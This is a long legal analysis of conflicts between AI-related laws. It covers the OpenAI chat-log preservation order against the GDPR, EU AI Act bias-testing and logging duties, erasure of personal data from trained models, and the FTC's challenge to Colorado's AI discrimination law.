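Privacy is hard to weigh in a proportionality test. James Francis, a former magistrate judge in the same court, explained in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* (2025) that the test balances costs and benefits in an economic sense. Judges would have to ask how much a privacy right is worth, which he called "a very odd question". They would not have to put a value on privacy if a law simply required deletion.

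### What OpenAI said about European law

The obvious candidate for such a law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The public text of OpenAI's objection does not mention it, but the technology site Dataconomy reported that OpenAI had argued the order conflicted with the GDPR and that Stein had rejected the argument. OpenAI's lawyers may have said more in the courtroom. In writing, they asked Stein to weigh burdens rather than to find that European law forbade compliance.

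OpenAI's public statement of 5 June includes the question of whether the order violates the GDPR. OpenAI replied that it was complying because it "must follow the law", and that the publishers' demand did not align with its privacy standards. It gave much the same reply in November, in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI did not answer yes or no either time. This may have been deliberate, because a yes would have told European regulators that OpenAI was breaking their law, while a no would have weakened its campaign against the order.

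OpenAI was blunter in a copyright case in India, where it said that any order to remove ChatGPT's training data would be inconsistent with its legal obligations in the United States, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Tells Indian Court U.S. Obligations Prevent Removing Training Data*.

### Whether the GDPR allowed OpenAI to keep the chats

Wang's order required OpenAI to keep a chat for months after a user in, say, Germany had deleted it, so that is the act to test against European law. Article 5 of the GDPR lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, a principle called storage limitation. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. Breaching either article can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover,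 whichever is higher.

It is less obvious which company owes each duty. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI arranged for an Irish subsidiary to provide ChatGPT to residents of Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) from February 2024. The publishers had sued OpenAI's American companies, so the Irish company might have to delete the logs while the American ones had to keep them. As with the invented deployer and developer, this would resolve the conflict only if the Irish and American companies held separate copies.

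Article 17 also has exceptions, and two of them matter here. The right to erasure does not apply to the extent that a company needs the data:

- to comply with a legal obligation under EU law or the law of a member state; or
- for the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims".

The exception for legal obligations does not help OpenAI, because it covers only obligations under EU or member state law, and an American court order is not one. However, the wording of the exception for legal claims does not restrict whose claims count or which country's courts must hear them, and a copyright suit in New York is plainly a legal claim.

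Commentators disagree about whether the GDPR lets a company keep data for a US court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) says the GDPR has exemptions for legal demands. Campbell, in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, reads the law more strictly, quoting Nathalie Moreno of the law firm Kennedys, who wrote that American discovery orders, "standing alone, cannot lawfully justify retention" of data that a company would otherwise delete. Campbell adds that OpenAI could not feasibly claim to have collected Europeans' chats in anticipation of litigation, and that keeping them for that purpose therefore breached the storage limit.

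Moreno is right about the exception for legal obligations, but the words "standing alone" leave room for another justification. The most likely one is the exception for legal claims, which Campbell does not discuss. If the point about anticipation were right, companies could hardly ever use that exception, because they rarely collect data in order to be sued.

A better argument for the strict view is that if a company may keep data simply because an American judge will punish it for deleting them, every American order to keep data for a lawsuit makes keeping them lawful in Europe. It is then hard to see why the EU limited the other exception to European law. The permissive view can meet this objection only if a European regulator decides for itself whether the data are "necessary" for the claims. OpenAI would also need a lawful ground under Article 6 for holding the chats. It could probably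 rely on its legitimate interest in defending itself, which it would have to balance against its users' interests.

The exception applies only to data needed for a legal claim, but OpenAI told Stein that the deleted chats would add nothing useful to the evidence it already had. If that was true, the exception did not apply, and OpenAI could not obey the order without breaking the GDPR. If the judges were right that users who evade paywalls might delete the evidence, OpenAI could keep at least some of the chats without breaking either law.

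Even so, the exception could hardly cover every chat that Europeans deleted that summer, including recipes and love letters. The publishers could answer that they needed irrelevant chats too, to measure how common copying was, but a random sample of deleted chats would have been enough for that. According to OpenAI, Wang endorsed a sampling exercise on 27 May but left the full order in place while the parties arranged it.

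OpenAI could therefore probably satisfy both laws for a sample of chats, and for chats that might contain news articles, by holding them in a locked store that only a few staff could open. OpenAI says it stored the data this way. For the remaining European chats, it appears that no action satisfied both laws while the order stood, unless one counts withdrawing from Europe or ceasing to record conversations.

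OpenAI and the publishers dispute whether the company could have picked out the relevant chats. In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to save only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers that includes the *Times*, alleged in a July 2026 motion for sanctions that this was false and that OpenAI had already built tools to search large sets of chats for their articles. The public copy of the motion omits much of the testimony behind these allegations. If the allegations are true, OpenAI did not tell the court about an option that could have met much of the American court's need while greatly reducing the conflict with European law.

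No European authority appears to have ruled on the retention. The Irish data protection authority would have been the natural one to do so. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary brought the company under a system in which one national regulator takes the lead.

### Articles 48 and 49

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Wang's order was not based on one. But it required OpenAI to keep data, not to transfer or disclose it, so Article 48 seems not to apply unless OpenAI had to move chats out of Europe to store them.

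Article 48 also lets a company use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. Article 49 provides one for transfers necessary for legal claims. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in 2018 guidelines that this ground can cover the exchange of evidence before a civil trial, but said a company should first consider whether anonymised data would be enough. A company that relies on Article 49 therefore faces much the same question about necessity as one that relies on the exception to erasure.

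In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million chats to the publishers. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, and OpenAI removed identifying details from them. The GDPR covers such data only if someone could still reasonably link it to a person.

Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that he saw no question about whether OpenAI kept the logs legally. He was contrasting the logs with secret and possibly illegal wiretaps in an earlier American case, so his remark does not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully keep chats that Europeans had deleted.

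### How American courts weigh foreign law

Preemption does not apply between a New York court order and a European law, so American courts use a different doctrine when foreign law restricts evidence. A judge may still order a company to do what foreign law forbids, but should consider that law when deciding what to order and how severely to punish disobedience.

The leading case on punishment is the Supreme Court's *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss holding company sued to recover property that the US government had seized as enemy assets during the Second World War. The government demanded a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities prohibited their disclosure under bank secrecy and economic espionage laws. The company obtained waivers, negotiated with the Swiss government and eventually produced more than 190,000 documents, but not everything the court had ordered,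 and the trial court dismissed its suit.

The Supreme Court agreed that the trial court could order production but reversed the dismissal, because the company had been unable to comply and had not acted out of "willfulness, bad faith, or any fault". Justice Harlan reasoned that the company was well placed to ask its own government to relax the rules. He left the trial judge free to draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing records, and suggested that a company that had deliberately sought the foreign prohibition would deserve less sympathy. Justice Sotomayor later proposed a similar approach for generic drug makers, who would have had to ask the regulator before pleading impossibility.

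*Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987) concerns the decision to order evidence in the first place. After a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa, its makers refused to supply documents except through an international evidence treaty. They relied on a French blocking law, which forbids people to comply with certain foreign demands. The Supreme Court held that such a law does not remove an American court's power to order production. Judges must consider comity, or respect for other countries' laws and interests, case by case. They look at how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available another way, and the national interests at stake. Federal courts in New York also consider the hardship to the company and its good faith.

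Four justices would have made litigants try the treaty first in most cases. Justice Blackmun, who wrote for them, doubted that American judges could weigh foreign interests against American ones without favouring their own side.

OpenAI could have made a respectable argument from the comity factors. The order covered every deleted chat, so it was hardly specific. Europeans had written their prompts in Europe, and the publishers could have used a sample or the billions of chats that OpenAI still had. But the order required only temporary storage under tight security, which intrudes less than disclosure. OpenAI did not make the comity argument in the public text of its objection. It asked Stein to cancel the whole order rather than exempt Europeans from it, and it did not mention seeking guidance or permission from any European regulator.

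OpenAI's good faith may still matter. The publishers allege that it kept deleting chats after 13 May and so had to replace more than a million of the 20 million it had agreed to produce. They say it considered complying, decided this would be hard and did nothing. In June 2025, however, OpenAI told Stein that it was already preserving prompts and replies. Wang put off a decision on penalties in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), and the publishers filed their fuller motion in July. If OpenAI did disobey, *Rogers* would help it only if the reason was foreign law rather than inconvenience.

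### Exempting European users

The two sides ended most of the conflict by agreement. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended as of 26 September. The agreement treats chats differently depending on where the user's request came from:

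| Deleted chats | Saved under the order before 26 September | Deleted by users from 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| From the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | OpenAI may erase them | OpenAI may erase them |
| From elsewhere | OpenAI must keep them | OpenAI may erase them |
| From accounts linked to listed web domains, wherever they originate | OpenAI must keep them | OpenAI must keep them |

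This segmentation let OpenAI follow European deletion rules for most European chats without disobeying the New York order. It also suggests that OpenAI could have separated those chats earlier. Wang had invited the parties to propose limits on preservation as early as 16 May. The parties gave no reason for the October exemption and did not mention the GDPR, but the exempted places all have similar data protection laws.

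The exemption and the GDPR do not cover exactly the same chats. The exemption covers those of an American who used ChatGPT in Paris. But the GDPR applies to the activities of a company established in the EU wherever it processes the data, so a German customer of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary who deleted a chat while on holiday in New York would probably still have GDPR rights over it, even though the exemption does not cover that chat.

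The listed domains leave another gap, because OpenAI must keep chats from accounts associated with them even if the chats come from Europe. The list has about ninety domains, mostly news sites, and two have Spanish addresses. The exception for legal claims is stronger here, because the publishers chose particular accounts instead of demanding everyone's chats. The agreement also leaves in place American litigants' general duty to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence, so OpenAI could still face a dispute over a European chat that it erased.

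The conflict did not arise for business customers with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI does not log their prompts or the model's replies, so it had nothing to preserve. Ordinary ChatGPT users would lose their chat history under the same arrangement.

The agreement also does not cure any earlier breach. Between May and September OpenAI held chats that Europeans had asked it to delete, and a regulator could still find that this violated the GDPR. OpenAI continues to store other users' deleted chats from April to September 2025. These go back to April, before the May order, presumably because OpenAI still had chats that users had deleted in the preceding 30 days. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the copyright claims were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November 2026, so the chats may remain in storage for some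 time.

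## Record-keeping and bias testing under the EU AI Act against data protection duties

Nobody had authority over both the New York court and the European Union, and neither could cancel the other's demand. Conflicts inside the EU are easier to remove because the same legislators wrote both the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In two places where the AI Act might have required what the GDPR forbids, they added wording to reconcile the two laws. Removing a person's data from a trained model is a technical problem rather than a conflict of laws. Engineers may not know how to do it, but no EU law requires a developer to leave the data there.

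### Testing for discrimination

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to examine the system's data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them.

Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 390 of 1,500 applicants, or 26%. That total reveals nothing about discrimination. A developer that also knew each applicant's ethnicity might find that the tool shortlisted 300 of 1,000 people in the majority and 90 of 500 in a minority, which is 30% against 18%. But Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about ethnicity, health, religion and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. (Sex and age are not on the list, so tests for those are easier.)

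Explicit consent is one exception, but some applicants would refuse, and those who agreed might not be representative of all applicants. Many developers would therefore have been required to test for bias but forbidden to use the data needed to do it.

The GDPR already contained a way out. Article 9(2)(g) allows EU or national law to authorise the use of sensitive data for reasons of "substantial public interest". The legislators did this in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They attached six conditions:

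- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (for example, replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
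- The developer's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

The exception widens what a developer may do under the GDPR. If synthetic data is good enough for bias testing, the developer can use it and obey both laws. If it isn't, the first condition is met and the exception becomes available. Complying with both laws is impossible only when the developer cannot meet one of the other conditions, for example because an employer holds the ethnicity records and may not hand them over.

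### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed extending this permission in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the extension is meant to let developers and deployers of all AI systems and models process sensitive data to find and correct bias. European data protection authorities accepted the idea with reservations. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 they asked legislators to allow such processing only where "strictly necessary" and to define its scope clearly.

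The AI part of the package, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) six days before that provision would have begun to apply and moved its permission to a new Article 4a with the same conditions. Deployers of high-risk systems can now use the permission, as can developers and deployers of other systems, if the suspected bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause prohibited discrimination. The "strictly necessary" requirement applies to all of them. The employer with the ethnicity records can therefore run the test itself.

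Developers of high-risk systems may rely on the permission in Article 4a now, but their Article 10 duty to look for bias begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Others may also test for bias but do not have to, because the wider permission in Article 4a creates no obligation.

The European Parliament's research service argued in *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025) that the GDPR seemed more restrictive than the AI Act about sensitive data, and that reform or guidance might be needed. The 2026 amendment addresses much of this concern. Its preamble calls bias detection a substantial public interest and explicitly ties the permission to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments as a whole "more cosmetic than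 real" and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. That seems fair about the postponed deadlines, but less so about Article 4a, which lets many more organisations test for bias.

A developer still has to predict whether a regulator will agree that synthetic data was inadequate. If it wrongly uses real ethnicity data, it breaks the GDPR, and if it wrongly relies on synthetic data, it may fail to meet Article 10. Some action satisfies both laws, but the developer may not be able to tell which. Guidance with worked examples would help more than another exception. A cautious company with no duty to test can choose not to, which breaks neither law but leaves undetected the discrimination that Article 4a was meant to expose.

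### Keeping logs for six months

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace what went wrong. For a system that identifies people remotely by their faces, the log must include the times of each use, the database searched and the input that led to a match, and much of that is personal data.

Article 19 of the AI Act requires developers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. The GDPR's storage limitation principle sets no fixed period. Both AI Act articles address the overlap by applying the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data".

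The relationship looks circular, because the AI Act defers to data protection law on how long logs are kept, while the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for obligations under EU law. The sensible reading is that the GDPR's storage limitation principle does not by itself "provide otherwise". It allows personal data to be kept for as long as the purpose requires, and complying with Article 19 is a purpose. If this general principle could shorten the six-month minimum, the minimum would mean very little. A more specific rule, such as a national limit on how long employers may keep monitoring records, could override the minimum.

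After six months, the company must justify keeping the logs any longer by the system's purpose. As with the invented laws that set limits of 180 and 365 days, some deletion dates satisfy both laws. The company can also reduce the tension between them by replacing names in the logs with codes or leaving out details not needed for tracing faults.

The log duties start on the same 2027 and 2028 dates as the bias duty. Until then, a company that keeps logs containing personal data cannot rely on Article 19 as its legal obligation to do so and needs another legal basis under the GDPR.

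### Erasing a person from a trained model

Besides the right to erasure in Article 17, the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16. Article 5 requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A company normally has one month to respond to a request, or three in complicated cases.

An engineer can't remove data from a language model by deleting a row, as they could in a customer database. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and each reflects many documents. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, describes the parameters as a complex mixture of the whole training dataset, which makes it difficult to remove one item by editing them.

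A developer would face this difficulty even if the GDPR were the only law it had to obey. The joint-compliance test assumes that a company can satisfy each law separately, which is in doubt here. There is no second authority to give way, so calling the problem a conflict of laws would be misleading.

The GDPR applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store any, so people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) was more cautious that December, concluding in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects and that regulators must examine each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining training subjects'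 personal data from it, whether through extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. The test includes means that the developer itself is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB has the better view. If someone can prompt a model to produce a person's phone number from its training data, it matters little that the model stored the number as weights rather than text. But the test is hard to apply, and two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

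### What complaints have led to

Complaints have not yet produced a clear ruling. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint that began in the Netherlands, when a person sought a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data was not indexed by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no match for the complainant's, but that such a search would miss other mentions of the person. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. When the regulator asked whether this was enough, the complainant did not respond, and the matter was treated as settled. The settlement did not require OpenAI to change any existing model.

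A harder case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered two of his children. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator that this violated the accuracy principle. On its case page, noyb asks for an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further to change its answers). The complaint passed to the Irish regulator, which was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

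When ChatGPT gives false information about a person, OpenAI has usually blocked answers about that person, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* notes, whereas the GDPR gives a right to correction. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes a task force of European regulators, which found that transparency measures, such as warning users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, are useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

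Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment leaves the erasure question open because none of the alleged breaches listed in ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* concerned erasure or accuracy. They included an unreported data leak and the lack of a legal basis for training.

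### What engineers can remove

Researchers call the removal of information from a trained model "unlearning". Exact methods aim to produce the model that training without the data would have produced. They usually split the training data into parts. A developer who trains 20 smaller models on separate parts and combines their answers can meet an erasure request by retraining only one of them. This suits a simple classifier better than a large language model, which developers normally train as a whole. Approximate methods need less computation and adjust the finished weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had not been trained on the data.

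*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximate unlearning methods can appear to remove text that a model still retains. The researchers applied several unlearning methods to language models of about seven billion parameters that had learned news articles or Harry Potter books. They then compressed the models by quantisation, a routine step that stores each weight less precisely to save memory. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. These methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change.

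The test used books and news rather than personal records, and deletions made with stronger methods may survive compression. But a developer who checked only the uncompressed model would have reported a deletion that a user could undo with ordinary software.

Finding what to remove is difficult too. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 people by comparing the probability each model gave to a true statement with the probabilities it gave to false alternatives. Associations with the true facts were stronger in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web. Such tests can turn a vague request into a list of facts to remove, but only if someone already knows the true facts. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) examines the open question of what would count as success for one individual, in models that handle images as well as text.

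Developers who prepare in advance have better options. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes recording the order of the training data and the random settings, so that a developer can later replay part of the training without the deleted items and get exactly the weights that training without them would have produced. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses saved earlier versions of a model to estimate and undo the influence of particular data. A developer that kept neither has fewer ways to comply, but this is partly a result of its own choices, since the GDPR has applied since 2018, before any of today's chatbots existed.

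### Filters, retraining and cost

The available measures do different things:

| Measure | Effect on answers | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks answers it recognises | None |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually suppresses the information | Uncertain |
| Retraining without the data | Removes the data as a source of answers | Removes its influence, if the developer found every copy |
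| Deleting the model | Ends them | Removes everything |

A filter may be a reasonable step against a false accusation, because the harm comes from people reading the accusation. It is less convincing as erasure, because the information stays in the weights and the developer can switch the filter off. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them can switch it off too. Filters that match names also block answers about other people with the same name.

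Developers can cite the EDPB's opinion in support of output filters and unlearning, which it lists as extra safeguards that may help a company show that its interest in processing the data outweighs people's rights. The EDPB warns against confusing such safeguards with steps the GDPR requires anyway, so the opinion gives no assurance that a filter satisfies an erasure request.

Retraining without the person's data would satisfy the request if the developer could find all of it. To take invented figures, if a training run costs €50 million and 1,000 people ask for erasure each month, a separate run for each person would cost €50 billion a month. A single monthly run for all of them would cost €50 million, or €50,000 per person. Retraining would be expensive, perhaps absurdly expensive, but it would be technically infeasible only if no known method could achieve the result at any price. On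 OpenAI's account to the Irish regulator, the step closest to being technically infeasible is finding every mention of a person in unstructured text.

The extent to which expense excuses a company depends on the law, and within the GDPR it varies by duty. The accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps. The duties to tell others about an erasure can be limited by the available technology, cost or disproportionate effort. The basic duty to erase in Article 17(1) has no such limits, which suggests that cost is no defence. But a regulator that finds a breach does not have to order the most expensive remedy. The EDPB lets regulators consider "technical and financial feasibility" when they choose a remedy, which can range from a fine to erasure of the whole model. A developer could therefore be in breach without having to retrain its model.

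Legislators could settle the matter openly, as they did for bias tests. The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus proposal would do so for sensitive data that ends up in an AI model despite efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, effectively prevent the model from using it in answers or disclosing it. Filters would then have a defined legal role, at least for that data. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the wider package was still in the legislative process in July.

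## The claim that state AI laws force companies to deceive consumers

EU legislators added an exception to the AI Act because testing for bias might otherwise have broken EU privacy law. In the United States, the federal government claims that state laws against biased AI conflict with a federal law against deceiving consumers. If that claim is right, the state laws have no effect under American preemption law.

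President Trump made the claim in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order singled out a Colorado law as one that could "force AI models to produce false results". It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain how federal law displaces state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Moriarty notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the FTC had 90 days to do this. The FTC took more than six months, publishing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 1 July, with public comments due by 31 July.

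The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving its users if it secretly steers an AI system away from what they expect, and that obeying a state law is no excuse. It adds that federal law displaces any state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, 2026). Few people would defend such a law, so the dispute is about whether any state has one.

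### Deception under Section 5

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To show deception, the FTC must establish three things, which ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out in its comments on the proposal:

- The company made a representation, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
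- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to find a customer whom the company actually deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. The company's motive is also irrelevant.

The FTC relies on advertising to establish the representation that companies made to consumers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the FTC believes companies have promised "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems give the best output the technology reasonably allows. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC's examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

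The FTC argues that reasonable consumers believe these promises, and cites a finding that people accept AI answers without further checking over 90% of the time. The agency considers secret steering material because customers may pay for a product that does not work as advertised, or rely on answers that were deliberately made worse.

One of the FTC's examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". If the company also advertises the model as accurate, this would be an ordinary case of deception. The FTC does not object to honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology, or to a system that blocks illegal content or cyberattacks.

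Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The agency has brought cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

The harder question is what AI companies have promised. ICLE points out that they warn users about errors; OpenAI, for example, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". But a company that warns users about mistakes has not told them that it designed the system to pursue a goal other than accuracy. Still, ICLE is right that the FTC should start from what each company said. A company that advertises a "safe, accurate, and secure" product has mentioned more than accuracy, so its customers have less reason to assume that accuracy always comes first.

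Several groups also object on free speech grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined a call to drop the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". ICLE considers chatbot answers protected speech and would limit the FTC largely to policing false advertising. If courts agree, Section 5 will require less of AI companies, so state laws will be less likely to conflict with it.

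### What Colorado's law requires

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the President criticised, would have required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). It never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

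The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Its main duties concern information:

- A developer must tell deployers what its product is for, what kinds of data it trained the product on, and what limitations and risks it knows of. It must also notify them of updates likely to have a material effect on the outputs.
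- A deployer must tell people that it uses such technology before the technology influences a decision about them.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played.
- That person can then ask how to correct wrong data, and can ask for a human to review the decision where this is commercially reasonable.

Developers and deployers must also keep records for at least three years. None of these duties requires anyone to change an output.

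The FTC objects to a different part of the law, section 6-1-1707, under which developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when their technology materially influences a decision. A court must divide the fault between them, and a developer is not liable for uses it did not intend, advertise or agree to. Unlike the 2024 law, the section does not create a separate duty to avoid discrimination.

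The FTC described Colorado as requiring companies to "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts". A disparate impact arises when a rule or model disadvantages a protected group, such as a racial minority, whether or not anyone intended it. The FTC's description fits the 2024 law, which Colorado later narrowed. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the agency acknowledged the changes but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because the threat of liability still puts "pressure" on developers to alter outputs.

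This argument has some merit, because a developer that could share the blame for a customer's discriminatory decisions has a reason to adjust its product. But the pressure comes from the anti-discrimination laws that section 6-1-1707 refers to, which also apply to landlords and employers who use no AI.

The FTC's example of distorted history also has little to do with Colorado's law, which concerns decisions such as whether someone gets a job or a flat. A chatbot answering a question about the past is not making such a decision. The law also excludes general chatbots, provided that nobody markets or intends them for these decisions and their usage policies forbid that use.

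### A tenant-screening model

Tenant screening is a better test of the FTC's claim, because Colorado's law covers housing leases and a developer might well change its model to avoid liability. Suppose a company sells landlords a model that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent. It tests three versions on 1,000 past tenants whose payment records it has. These figures are invented:

| Version | Majority tenants it recommends | Minority tenants it recommends | Correct predictions |
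|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 560 of 800 (70%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 850 |
| Ignores eviction cases that a court dismissed | 568 of 800 (71%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 852 |
| Ignores dismissed cases and credit history | 576 of 800 (72%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 830 |

Suppose also that Colorado's housing law prohibits unjustified disparate impacts. Such rules in the United States usually let a business keep a practice it needs, unless an alternative would meet the same need with less harm to the disadvantaged group.

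Such a rule would probably require the company to ignore dismissed eviction cases. That would raise the minority group's rate from 45% to 55% and make the predictions slightly more accurate. Landlords wanted the best available prediction and would get a better one, so the change would deceive nobody, even if the company never mentioned it. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, makes a similar point against the FTC in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, disputing that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

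Ignoring credit history as well narrows the gap between the groups to seven percentage points, but the model makes 22 more mistakes than when it ignores only the dismissed cases. If the company advertises this version as the most accurate it can build, it misleads landlords about something they care about, and the FTC is right that Colorado law would be no defence.

The company could avoid this in two ways. It could ignore only the dismissed cases, since the usual kind of rule may not require it to give up a useful predictor such as credit history. Or it could ignore credit history too and tell landlords that it gave up some accuracy to narrow the gap between groups. It could still take the second option even if a court decided that state law required it to drop credit history.

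The company can therefore comply with both state and federal law. This would be impossible only if Colorado required the company to change the model and also to hide the change or lie about it, which Colorado does not do. The new law requires the company to notify landlords already using a model if it makes a change likely to materially affect the scores. The notice does not have to give the reason for the change, so it might not satisfy the FTC, but the company is free to include the reason.

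### Whether disclosure would be enough

The FTC recognises disclosure as a way to comply. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency as saying that steering is likely to deceive "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications". An FTC summary in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by describing its model's aims truthfully. The company must make clear that it is putting other aims ahead of those its customers would expect.

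The FTC sets a high standard for disclosure. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later marketing contradicts might not be either. The further a product departs from what customers expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be. Steptoe still concludes that a clear and persistent notice is at least one way to comply with both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's.

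It is less clear what the notice should say. Arnold & Porter ask whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. They also ask how often a company must repeat a notice, and what happens when a customer modifies the model. The screening company could address most of these questions in its contracts and its reports to landlords. Disclosure would be harder for a general chatbot, because it balances many aims and its users would probably not read a long list of them.

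Disclosure may also cost the company sales. Some landlords would switch to a competitor that kept credit history, and others might ask for a discount. These costs create only a tension between the two laws.

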